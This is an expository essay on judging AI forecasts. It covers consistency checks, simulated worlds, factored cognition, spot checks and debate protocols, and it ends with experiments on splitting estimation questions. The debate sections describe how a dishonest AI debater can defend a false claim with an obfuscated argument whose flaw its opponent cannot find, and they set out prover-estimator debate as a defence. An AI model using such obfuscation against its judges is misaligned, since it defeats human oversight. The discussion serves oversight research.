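The simplest consistency rule is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1. In 1937 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti considered a forecaster who accepts any bet, for or against, at the probabilities they state. He showed that the probabilities are consistent if and only if no combination of bets guarantees the forecaster a loss. A combination that does guarantee a loss is called a Dutch book.

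*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster who gave both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the 2024 presidential election. A bettor could sell this forecaster two tickets for $0.60 each, one that pays $1 if the Democrats win and one that pays $1 if the Republicans win. The bettor would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

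Conditional forecasts have to fit together too. Suppose a forecaster gives a Democratic win a 50% chance, a bad economy after such a win a 60% chance, and both events together a 40% chance. By the product rule the last figure should be 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. The bettor then makes three trades with the forecaster:

- selling, for $0.40, a ticket that pays $1 if the Democrats win and the economy is bad;
- buying, for $0.60, a ticket that pays $1 if the economy is bad after a Democratic win, with a refund if the Democrats lose;
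- buying, for $0.30, a ticket that pays $0.60 if the Democrats win.

These trades cost the bettor $0.50 overall before the election. Afterwards the bettor receives $0.60 in every case:

| Outcome | Ticket sold | Conditional ticket | Ticket on a win | Bettor's final profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats lose | 0 | +$0.60 (refund) | 0 | $0.10 |
| Democrats win, economy bad | −$1.00 | +$1.00 | +$0.60 | $0.10 |
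| Democrats win, economy not bad | 0 | 0 | +$0.60 | $0.10 |

The profit equals the gap between 40% and 30%. Anyone can calculate it on the day of the forecast, so this kind of test works just as well for questions about 2050.

### How often models contradict themselves

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed these tests to find mistakes in systems whose answers people can't judge directly, and found many in the models of the time. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but GPT-3.5's total was off by more than 0.2 in 53% of cases, and GPT-4's in 11%. Some forecasts even had sporting records getting worse over time. Telling GPT-4 to consider the opposite question as well reduced the 11% to 3%, but did not make its answers to reworded questions more consistent.

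Paleka and colleagues then tested whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. They took 242 questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 written from news articles, about events in mid-2024 whose outcomes they knew. A model generated related questions, and each forecaster answered every question separately. The researchers measured inconsistency by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. The table shows how strongly inconsistency correlated with the Brier score for four of their ten checks. A high positive number means the forecasters who contradicted themselves more also tended to be less accurate.

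| Rule | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Reworded questions get the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional rule predicted accuracy well on both sets, but it was the best of ten, so its strong result is more likely to be partly luck. Models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, correlated with their Brier scores almost as strongly as the ten checks did overall, at 0.55 on platform questions and 0.38 on news questions. Much of the connection between consistency and accuracy may therefore exist because better models are better at both. A second measure of inconsistency, based on how unlikely a contradiction would be to arise from random noise, correlated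 more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66.

Newer models still give inconsistent probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 of them for the probability that a share's next-day return would fall in various ranges. In one case a model gave 0.4000 for a small loss, 0.3833 for a small gain and 0.8167 for either. If each probability were the price in dollars of a ticket paying $1 when the event happened, a bettor could buy the first two tickets for 78.33 cents, sell the third for 81.67 cents and make 3.3 cents whatever the share did.

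The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2 cents per dollar staked against the most consistent model and 20 cents against the least consistent. The models' Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings were very similar, with a correlation of 0.91. Some of the models' training data may have included the outcomes, which makes their accuracy scores less reliable.

The contradictions of the most consistent model, GPT-OSS-120B, grew when the user added irrelevant remarks, about tenfold in the worst cases. The worst remarks included a gut feeling that the probability was 70%, but even mentioning a phone battery at 70% had a noticeable effect. This fits the complaint by Elicit's co-founder Andreas Stuhlmüller that models change their estimates too easily.

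Contradictions almost disappeared when the researchers put all 14 questions about a share in one prompt. A model that sees the questions together can make its forecasts consistent without knowing anything more about the share.

### Whether removing contradictions improves accuracy

Yuan and colleagues describe a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest consistent pair is 45% for both. This change lowers the sum of the two squared errors in every possible case:

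| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate does not win by 1% | 0.410 | 0.405 |
| Candidate wins by at least 1% but less than 5% | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Candidate wins by at least 5% | 0.610 | 0.605 |

Moving a set of forecasts to the nearest consistent set always lowers their total squared error, but it can raise the error on the one question the user cares about. If the first forecast moves from 40% to 45% and the candidate loses, its squared error rises from 0.16 to 0.20. Accuracy on the original question improves only if the related forecasts contain useful information about it.

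Paleka and colleagues tried an automatic correction of this kind with the small model GPT-4o-mini. The software wrote related questions, collected the model's forecasts and adjusted them to remove the contradiction. The adjusted forecasts followed the rules used for the correction more closely, but they did not reliably follow other rules better or become more accurate.

Yuan and colleagues had more success in November 2026 by using the reasons behind the forecasts. For each question, one model writes related questions, such as its opposite, a full set of alternatives, and easier or harder versions of the same event. GPT-5.1 researches and forecasts each one separately. A smaller model then reads all the forecasts and their reasoning and gives each question a new probability. The researchers trained this model to be accurate and consistent without moving too far from the original forecasts.

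They tested the method on 1,587 questions that ForecastBench released between May and July 2026. The table shows the change in the Brier score, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Trained model that reads forecasts and reasoning | −9.3% |
| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% |
| Nearest consistent set | −2.8% |
| Trained model that reads forecasts only | −2.7% |
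| Untrained model that makes the forecasts consistent | +4.0% |

The full method also reduced contradictions by 82–90%. The nearest consistent set and the untrained model both removed them entirely, but the nearest consistent set improved accuracy only a little and the untrained model made it worse. Most of the gain therefore came from the additional reasoning rather than from consistency itself. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) notes that training on outcomes can also make forecasts more consistent, even when consistency is not the goal, and this happened when OpenForecaster was trained.

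The new method makes the forecast harder for a person to oversee. The smaller model answers only "yes" or "no", and the software uses the probability of "yes" as the forecast. A reader can examine GPT-5.1's reasons for the original number, but the smaller model gives no reasons for changing it.

### Consistent and wrong

A forecaster can pass these tests and still be useless. Answering 50% to every question satisfies seven of Paleka and colleagues' ten rules. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. Someone who dates every AI milestone two years too late can also be consistent. Consistency tests can't detect an error that affects all of a forecaster's answers in the same way.

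Consistency tests are more useful as a warning. A contradiction proves that at least one forecast is wrong, and a person can see this without knowing the subject. But the contradiction doesn't show which forecast is wrong, so someone still has to look at the evidence. Software could flag contradictions for users, as Ought proposed for the second stage of its handover.

Researchers also don't know whether consistency predicts accuracy over long periods. The correlations found so far come from forecasts of events within a few months or of the next day's share prices. Paleka and colleagues have published 900 questions that resolve in or before 2028, with 3,000 consistency checks. Researchers can use them to score models' consistency now and find out in 2028 whether the more consistent models were more accurate.

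### Worlds that can be replayed

Researchers can use simulations to get answers that the real world doesn't provide. In 2017 IARPA, which had funded the ACE tournament, proposed rerunning games of *Civilization* to score forecasts of what might have been. The Forecasting Research Institute now uses Freeciv, a free version of the game, in which civilizations build cities, develop technology and fight wars. It published *ForecastBench-Sim* in June 2026 (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) and a larger version under the same title in November (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026).

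In the November version, five computer-controlled civilizations play for 60 turns. The software saves the game and writes a report on each civilization's cities, treasury, technology and relations with the others. Language models read the report and forecast what will happen by a later turn. The software then continues the same game 1,000 times with different random events, whereas the real world would produce only one outcome. If a civilization captures a city in 300 of these runs, the true probability is 30%, and a forecast of 50% has an error of (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04.

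Researchers also use the repeated runs to answer conditional questions. They estimate the probability of Y given X by counting how often Y happens in the runs where X happens. For causal questions, they load the saved game, change one thing and continue. Lee and colleagues did this in the June version by giving one civilization 500 extra gold, or by changing its government to a republic.

The November tests covered 24 models. In Freeciv, the researchers told each model one true fact about the later game and asked it to revise an earlier forecast. When the fact should have moved the probability by more than five percentage points, the models moved it in the right direction 86–94% of the time. But they often got the size of the change wrong, and on average the revised forecasts were no better than the originals.

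Their original forecasts were also poor. After learning the fact, the models had an average error of 0.119. Someone who ignored the fact but knew the correct earlier probability would have had an error of only 0.015. The models therefore struggled with conditional questions in Freeciv largely because they struggled to forecast Freeciv at all. None of them beat a baseline based on how often similar events happened in other games.

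They did better on a causal question in a simulated epidemic. The models read about an outbreak among 5,000 simulated people and forecast new infections if 25%, 50% or 90% of them received a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models that gave complete answers beat a simple baseline that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models were generally more accurate. But even without a vaccine, only seven of 24 models forecast the epidemic better than standard equations based on the same report.

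Simulations can also produce enough rare events to test how well models forecast them. In a version of the city-building game *SimCity*, Lee and colleagues selected events that had at most a 5% chance of happening and an average chance of 1.5%. Every model overestimated these chances, with average forecasts between 5% and 30%. More capable models overestimated them less.

These tests somewhat exaggerate the models' errors, because the 1,000 runs start from the full saved game while the models see only a summary. The researchers also used the lowest reasoning setting where they could, so the scores probably understate what the models can do.

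### Rapid growth that may stop

In May 2026, Merrill, Lee and Karger of the same institute reported in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models can be worse forecasters. They tested this on quantities that grow faster and faster but may suddenly stop growing or collapse, such as infections early in an epidemic. The models gave five percentiles instead of a single probability. These included a median and a 90th percentile, a value that the outcome should exceed only 10% of the time.

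The cleanest test used 50 artificial epidemics. The models received 60 days of rising, unlabelled case numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. In each epidemic, public health measures later brought the numbers down. More capable models made worse forecasts, with a correlation of −0.62 between general capability and accuracy. When the numbers grew in a straight line before a similar fall, the correlation was +0.61. The problem therefore came from accelerating growth combined with a sudden change, not from the change alone.

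More capable models were better at recognizing the accelerating growth, and they raised their upper percentiles to match it. When growth stopped, those percentiles were far too high. The researchers found the same pattern in data on Covid-19, measles, hyperinflation and US house prices before the 2008 crash. In a forecast for Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could stabilize prices but still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. A reviewer who checked only whether the reasoning mentioned the main risk would have approved the forecast.

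Yes/no questions can hide such errors. Suppose two forecasters both give a 30% chance that weekly cases will exceed 1,000. One thinks a bad outcome would mean 2,000 cases, and the other thinks it would mean two million. If there are 500 cases, both get a Brier score of 0.09. The researchers instead used a score that adds up the squared errors over every possible threshold, which penalizes the second forecaster much more. In Freeciv, more capable models did better on yes/no questions but worse on the most distant numerical questions.

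The researchers chose the Covid-19, housing and hyperinflation data because they knew the trend had broken, so these data can't show how often models fail this way. Only the measles data covered ordinary years as well as severe ones. Telling the models that the numbers were Covid-19 cases reversed the pattern, but similar information did not help with hyperinflation.

The November study partly contradicts the May one. Lee and colleagues found that more capable models made better numerical forecasts in Freeciv at every time horizon they tested, and that the models' upper percentiles were too low. In the measles data, 82% of outcomes at 20 weeks were above the models' 75th percentile, when no more than 25% should have been. Both results could be true if models are slightly too low in most seasons and far too high in a few, because a few large errors can dominate an average score. The November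 test also ended at turn 210, while the May study found its clearest reversal at turn 270.

### What carries over to the real world

The measles results are some evidence that models make similar errors in games and in reality. Models that did well in the November simulations also tended to do well on Metaculus (a correlation of 0.90) and on Prophet Arena, which uses live market questions (0.86), but the correlation with ForecastBench was weaker, at 0.37.

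These correlations may largely reflect general capability, because models that are better at most tasks would rank higher on every list. After Lee and colleagues adjusted for this, the correlations were 0.59, 0.67 and −0.25, and none was clearly different from zero. The simulations may measure a separate forecasting skill, but the study had too few models to show it. Freeciv has fixed rules and opponents that don't adapt as people do. Nobody has yet tested whether practice in such worlds improves forecasts about the real one.

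Alexander suggests that the simulations could be informative even if games are much easier to forecast than reality, because the drop in accuracy from ordinary to conditional to causal questions might be similar in both. The institute's planned benchmark could test this for conditional questions. For causal questions, the closest real-world equivalent is probably randomized trials, which compare people who did and did not receive a treatment. Models could forecast the results before publication.

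## When checking the parts is enough: the theory

Neither consistency tests nor simulations show whether a particular forecast about 2050 deserves belief, so a user may turn to the written reasoning instead. When it is too long to read in full, Ought expected the user to check parts of it. Checking parts gives good grounds for trusting the conclusion only if four conditions hold:

- errors too small to notice in any single part do not add up to a large error in the conclusion;
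- the parts combine in a valid way;
- no part is missing;
- a reviewer can judge each part without seeing the rest.

### Factored cognition

Ought's plan relied on factored cognition, the idea that people or machines can divide difficult thinking into many small and mostly independent tasks. Ought's *Factored Cognition* starts with a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. She can hand tasks to 100 copies of herself, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers arrive immediately. If every copy can call on 100 more, she has 10,100 assistants, who together work about 2,500 hours. A third layer raises the total to more than 250,000 hours, though nobody works for longer than 15 minutes.

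The idea is central to iterated distillation and amplification, the AI researcher Paul Christiano's proposal for training AI systems. A model learns to imitate a person who has such assistants. Copies of the model then serve as the assistants, and the process repeats. In a 2018 presentation, also titled *Factored Cognition*, Ought argued that a bad outcome could then come about only through a series of reasoning steps that people had endorsed. Ought called this "far from a guarantee" of good behaviour, but a better starting point than the alternatives.

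Critics doubt that most problems divide this way. Companies split work among people who mostly want to help one another, and they still lose time and information when work passes from one person to another. A persuasive but wrong answer may also pass from assistant to assistant because nobody sees enough of the problem to notice the mistake. And experts often know things from experience that they could not set out as a series of reasons. Someone who has followed elections for thirty years may be right to distrust a poll but unable to list steps that a stranger could check. Production lines and markets do divide some very complex work successfully, so the disagreement is about how many problems can be divided this way.

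### Small errors in a five-step forecast

Suppose a user asks whether a city will open its planned tram line by the end of 2030. An automated forecaster finds five things that all have to happen:

- the council approves the money;
- a court rejects the residents' legal challenge;
- a builder accepts the contract at the planned price;
- construction finishes in time;
- the safety authority approves the line.

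The forecaster gives each step an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying the five gives 0.8⁵, or 33%. If the correct figure for each step is 70%, the forecast should be 0.7⁵, or 17%. A reviewer who reads the evidence about the legal challenge may well find 80% reasonable, but she would probably have found 70% reasonable too. She can approve all five steps this way and end up with a forecast about twice as high as it should be.

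The error grows this much because all five mistakes go in the same direction. Suppose instead that the true chance of each step is 80%, and the forecaster is equally likely to say 70% or 90%, independently each time. Its answers average 33%, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The mistakes partly cancel, though some answers will still be far off.

Errors in automated forecasts probably won't cancel this way, because the forecasters tend to answer too close to 50%. If each of five steps has a 90% chance and the model estimates 80% for each, its final forecast is 33% when the right answer is 59%. Applying the AIA Forecaster's Platt scaling to that final forecast would make it worse, turning 33% into 22%. Applying the same formula to each step before multiplying gives 65%. Software can easily correct this bias in a direct forecast, but the correction has to work differently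 when the forecaster splits the question.

### Steps that depend on one another

The product rule requires each probability to be conditional on the earlier steps, which is easy to get wrong when separate workers, or separate copies of a model, each estimate one step.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the city's economy stays strong. If it does, each step has a 95% chance of success, and if it doesn't, each has a 65% chance. Looked at alone, every step has an 80% chance, so a reviewer who checks the steps one at a time finds nothing wrong. But the chance that all five succeed is

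0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5 × 0.65⁵ ≈ 0.44,

which is 11 percentage points higher than the product of the separate figures. Each success is a sign that the economy is strong, which makes the next success more likely. The correct chances to multiply, in order, are about 80%, 83%, 85%, 88% and 90%.

The error can be much larger. If a reviewer knows only that each of five steps has an 80% chance of succeeding, the chance that all five succeed could be anything from 0% to 80%. It is 80% if the steps always succeed or fail together. It is 0% if exactly one of the five always fails, for example because the city has only enough staff to complete four.

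As with causal forecasts, the remedy is to treat a strong and a weak economy separately. But a worker who sees only one step is unlikely to realize that the economy affects all five.

### Missing routes and missing steps

The tram line could also open in a way that the forecast leaves out. Suppose there is a 30% chance that, if the city's plan fails at any point, the national government takes over and opens the line by 2030. The forecast should then be 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.30, or 53%. The original forecast of 33% would be 20 points too low even if every number used to calculate it were correct.

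Leaving out a necessary step has the opposite effect, making the forecast too high. If the line also needs a new electricity substation, which has an 80% chance of being ready, the original 33% falls to 26%. A reviewer who suspects that something is missing can therefore at least work out whether the forecast is too high or too low.

Ngo recommended sub-questions partly to cover unlikely outcomes. In her example about job offers after a master's degree, she allowed a 1% chance that the student would not graduate and a 10% chance of a complete change of subject. A forecaster can also add an entry for "some other way". This gives the reviewer a number to question, although neither the forecaster nor the reviewer has much basis for estimating the chance of a route nobody has thought of.

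People find it hard to spot gaps even in short arguments. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) had judges assess 49 arguments for claims about film reviews. Each judge saw only one step, such as a claim with a few supporting and opposing quotations, and never the whole review. An argument passed only if the judges accepted every step. Ought found nine arguments for false claims that had passed. In eight of them, the judges had not noticed that evidence for part of a claim was missing.

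The conclusion of one of these arguments was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting points established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. None established that the politics was the reason for his excitement, and he actually cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The rebuttal writer couldn't point out this gap, because the rules allowed only quotations from the review, and no quotation shows that something is absent. The judges disagreed widely and the number of errors changed a lot with the scoring rule, so the experiment is better evidence of why such checks fail than of how often they do.

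### Parts that mislead out of context

In some arguments from the same experiment, each judge reasoned well from what they were shown but still reached the wrong answer. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists. Quotations from a review called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which supports the claim, but the rest of the review made clear that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate. In Ought's description of the pattern, the claim looks more than 60% likely with the quotation alone and less than 10% likely with the full text.

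A forecast about the tram line could mislead in the same way. One step might cite the transport minister's promise that construction will finish in 2029. Someone who reads only that step would see decent evidence, but the promise is much weaker evidence once they know that she earlier promised 2025 and then 2027.

Giving reviewers more context would help, but it would also make each part harder to judge. Ought believed individual steps were already too complex for the judges in eight of the nine false arguments that passed. Some parts were therefore too complicated to assess reliably even though they were too small to include the decisive information.

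### The arithmetic of spot checks

Reading every part is often impractical, so a reviewer may pick some at random. If one of 50 steps is faulty and she reads 10, she has a 20% chance of reading the faulty one. She would have to read 48 to raise this to 95%. Random checks work far better when there are many faults.

| Faulty steps among 50 | Chance that reading 10 includes at least one |
|---|---|
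| 1 | 20% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 10 | 92% |

These figures assume that she recognizes every fault she reads. If she recognizes only half of them, her chance of catching a single faulty step falls to 10%.

Whether spot checks are enough therefore depends on how many faults it takes to change the conclusion. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) formalise this as a theorem in *How to Avoid Debate*. They consider an AI system that has carried out a long computation, some steps of which require human judgement. For example, the system may have written a legal contract in which people would have to judge whether each passage is correct. A checker with little time wants to verify the result without trusting the system.

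Chen and colleagues prove that the checker can do this with few human judgements if the result would stay the same when a small share of the judgements were wrong. In one version of their method, the number needed depends on that share, not on the length of the computation. Simple sampling shows why. Suppose a conclusion can be wrong only if more than 10% of the judgements behind it are wrong. If it is wrong, a random sample of 30 judgements has about a 96% chance of including a wrong one, whether there are 300 in total or three million.

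Some computations have no such shortcut. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier proof of this by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. If the result depends on every answer being right, the checker has to check every answer.

The tram forecast is fragile in this sense, because one badly wrong step can ruin it. A forecast based on 20 similar projects is sturdier. If eight of them opened on time, the base rate is 40%, and misreading one project's record moves it only to 35% or 45%. Chen and colleagues suggest making other tasks sturdier by asking a question several times, in different words or of different people, and taking the majority answer. This corrects random slips, but it doesn't help if everyone asked has the same wrong belief.

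The method also requires an exact program for combining the judgements, so that the system can prove mathematically that it followed the program. A forecast calculated by multiplying stated probabilities could meet this requirement, but a number chosen after weighing considerations in an essay could not.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A reviewer could have an opponent point to the weakest step instead of picking steps at random. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between two AI systems, with a person as the judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first traces the calculation, the second disputes one step of the trace, and after a few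 more exchanges they disagree only about which version of a software library is in use. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

This makes checking one part enough, provided the opponent can find the faulty part. Beth Barnes and Christiano showed in 2020 that the opponent may be unable to do this, and called the difficulty the obfuscated arguments problem. A debater can present a long argument for a false conclusion, and both sides may know the argument contains an error without being able to say where it is.

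The clearest example comes from mathematics. The number 8,633 is not prime, because it equals 89 × 97. A dishonest debater could claim that it is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges, and assert that none of the ranges contains a factor. With a number this small, the opponent soon finds 89 and challenges the range that contains it. If the number is large enough, a quick test can still show that it isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors quickly. The opponent then knows that one of the assertions is false but has no practical way to tell which.

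Barnes and Christiano also described a general recipe for defending a false conclusion. The debater picks any statement that is about as likely to be true as not, then makes two claims: that the statement is true, and that if it is true, so is the conclusion. Exactly one of these claims must be false, but the opponent doesn't know which. The debater can then split both claims in a similar way, into four, eight or sixteen, only one of which is false. Such arguments also came up in practice, when Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems.

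The judge cannot reject every long argument whose critic says "there is a mistake somewhere", because a dishonest critic can say this about a sound argument. Checking a few steps hardly helps the judge tell a sound argument from a flawed one, because nearly every step in the flawed one is right too.

Forecasters face a similar problem when a base rate contradicts a detailed plan. Suppose only one in ten comparable building projects finished on time, but a schedule with 60 plausible steps has this one finishing on time. The base rate is a good reason to think some steps are too optimistic, but it does not show which.

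### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, splits its claim into parts. Its opponent, the estimator, states how likely each part is to be true and how the parts depend on one another. The prover then chooses a part whose estimated probability it thinks is wrong, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and splits that part in turn. The debate continues until a part is simple enough for a person to judge.

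The prover starts with a higher score if the estimator considers its main claim likely. After that, it gains points when it correctly says whether an estimate was too high or too low, and loses points when it picks the wrong direction, in both cases in proportion to the estimate's error. That error is the difference between the estimator's earlier probability for a claim and the probability implied by its new estimates for the parts. In the last round, it is the difference between the estimate and the person's verdict. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

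Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can say that each part is 90% likely to be true but that they are certainly not all true. Whichever part the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover does the same with that part, the next estimate is off by about one point. Because the estimator stated its uncertainty accurately, the prover earns very little from these errors and nothing for its main claim, which the estimator gave no chance of being true.

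Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can always find probabilities that the prover cannot, on average, tell from the truth. The prover therefore can't expect to gain by being dishonest. For it to gain by being honest, it must also be able to beat an estimator that unfairly gives its parts low probabilities. This requires what they call stability, which they measure with a number ρ (rho). If each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong.

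The paper's example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective, in a case where two-thirds of them do. Overturning that majority would require a quarter of the favourable studies to be wrong. If each has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, this can happen at most 4% of the time, however the flaws are connected, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 50 necessary steps, a single error overturns the conclusion. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion can be wrong up to 50% of the time, so ρ is 50.

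The method rejects a true claim if all the arguments for it are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the safe side, since the method can't distinguish these arguments from obfuscated ones. A forecasting tool that used the method could reject many correct forecasts that depend on a long series of events.

The guarantee is also limited to averages over many questions, so the judge may still reach the wrong verdict on a particular one. The bound on the estimator's work rises steeply with the number of parts in each split, *q*, because it contains the factor 2^(3*q*). Three parts give a factor of 512, and ten give about a billion. The guarantee requires the two systems to have similar knowledge, because a much stronger prover could hide things from the estimator.

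The judge's mistakes also remain a problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) report in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. They acknowledge that someone must then have reason to believe the evidence is independent. Forecasters often can't be sure it is, because sources that all err in the same direction, like the film revenue estimates in FABench, can look like independent confirmation.

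Barnes replied in the comments that the result was impressive but should not much change anyone's view of how serious the problem is. She thought the method did not solve her original examples and excluded any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof. She was commenting on an earlier definition of stability, which contained an error that three later co-authors found and fixed. The corrected definition, published in July 2026, no longer excludes a chain of 50 steps. But when ρ is 50, the method has no clear advantage over following steps at random, so her objection still largely holds.

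The first attempt to train models this way did not get far enough to test whether it prevents obfuscation. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) used small language models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to debate answers to reading-comprehension questions. The estimator's probabilities did not reliably improve, and in one published example they stayed near 50% at every level. The prover hardly changed its behaviour, and the parts it gave often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

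Guan and Hou argue that small scale alone does not explain the failure. Their evidence is weak, because all their models were small and training the largest for 120 rounds took four days. They do show that incentives that work in theory are of little use until the models can split a question sensibly.

### How forecasts differ from proofs

A proof is the extreme case of a fragile argument because one wrong step can invalidate it, but a computer can check every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using proof-checking software for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. A forecast usually combines a chain of steps with claims of this second kind. The tram forecast has a chain of five steps, and the evidence for one step may be a large set of similar cases.

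Neither software nor the eventual ruling can verify that the court has an 80% chance of rejecting the legal challenge. But courts decide many such cases, so the user can check how often challenges failed when the same forecaster gave this figure. Ngo described Ought's approach to forecasting events a century away as breaking them into parts that others can evaluate and on which forecasters can become calibrated.

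This kind of record can reveal errors that a reviewer would miss. After about 64 independent cases, the difference between a stated 80% and a true rate of 70% is roughly twice the standard error, which is enough to detect it with reasonable confidence. The user then no longer has to judge by reading which figure seems more sensible.

A good record on the parts doesn't show that the forecaster has combined them correctly or found them all. In the example with the strong and weak economy, a forecaster who gives every step 80% would be perfectly calibrated, but multiplying those figures gives 33% instead of 44%. To detect this, the user needs scores on conditional questions, such as how often builders finished on time in cities where the earlier steps had succeeded. The user can also ignore the steps and check what share of tram lines that reached the same stage opened by the planned date. If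 that share is very different from the product of the step probabilities, the forecaster may have missed a route, a step or a dependence.

For the most distant questions, forecasters have a track record on only some of the parts. Whether people will live on Mars in 2050 depends partly on rocket launches and government budgets, and forecasts of those can be scored every year. It also depends on whether people can stay healthy there for years, which nobody has tried. Suppose the probabilities of the parts with a track record multiply to 30%, and experts' estimates for the untested part range from 10% to 90%. The forecast then lies between 3% and 27%, and most of the remaining disagreement is about human health.

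## Does splitting a question improve the answer? Experiments with people and models

Splitting a question can make the answer more accurate, easier to check, or both. Nearly all the experiments so far have measured accuracy, by comparing direct answers with answers built from parts.

### One question asked both ways

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 students at the Wharton School up to five quantities to estimate. One was the number of packs of Polaroid colour film that Americans used in 1970. Half the students answered directly. The other half estimated six other things:

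- the US population;
- the size of the average family;
- the share of families that owned a camera;
- the share of those that owned a Polaroid camera;
- the number of packs each Polaroid owner used in a year;
- the share of Polaroid film that was colour film.

Suppose a student answers 200 million people, four to a family, 70%, 20%, five packs and 80%. Dividing the population by the family size gives 50 million families, and multiplying by the other four numbers gives 28 million packs. The true figure was 51 million, about 1.8 times the student's estimate.

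The researchers measured every error as such a factor, so a perfect answer scored 1. They tested three groups of about 50 students. On the film question, splitting reduced the median error from 21.1 to 2.1 in one group, from 10.2 to 7.0 in another and from 5.1 to 2.7 in the third. Across all questions and groups, splitting did significantly better in nine of 13 comparisons and worse in one. Splitting also prevented many very large errors. When students estimated US tobacco production, 64% of direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of split answers.

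Two of the researchers and another professor wrote the sub-questions for these students, trying to pick parts that people would know something about. In a follow-up, 11 students who split two questions themselves did worse on both than 11 students who were given a ready-made split, though the difference could have been due to chance.

### When splitting helps and when it hurts

The gains were largest where the students knew least. Splitting made almost no difference to their estimates of the number of American families, which were already close. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, therefore predicted that splitting would help mainly with quantities that are both very large and very uncertain, because people have little feel for such numbers. They had an example from their own work, a 1975 question about how many postcards Philadelphia's high schools had sent to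 a radio contest. The answer was 66.5 million, but the published article gave it as 66.5 billion, and other papers repeated the error.

They tested the prediction on 280 people and ten quantities. The table gives the typical error as a factor.

| Quantity | True value | Direct | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
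| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US (square miles) | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
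| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting the question improved the estimates of five of the six large quantities and worsened three of the four small ones. Among the large quantities, only the gains for area, accidents and wheat were clearly larger than chance would explain.

MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that splitting helps only when people are unsure about the whole and the parts are easier to estimate. People were unsure about Argentine immigration too, since the upper quartile of their direct estimates was ten times the lower quartile. But they disagreed just as much about each of the parts, so splitting replaced one hard question with several equally hard ones.

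MacGregor's 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, gives the same advice and also recommends splitting a problem in more than one way where possible and combining the results. Green, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) report in *Forecasting Principles* that the review covered 15 tests from three studies and found that splitting reduced error by 42% when uncertainty was high.

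Splitting seems to help more by preventing wild guesses than by producing precise answers. Across MacGregor and Armstrong's ten quantities, 10.9% of direct answers came within 10% of the truth, compared with 9.0% of split answers. People who split the problem were a little less overconfident, expecting about 33% of their answers to be that close, while people who answered directly expected 39%.

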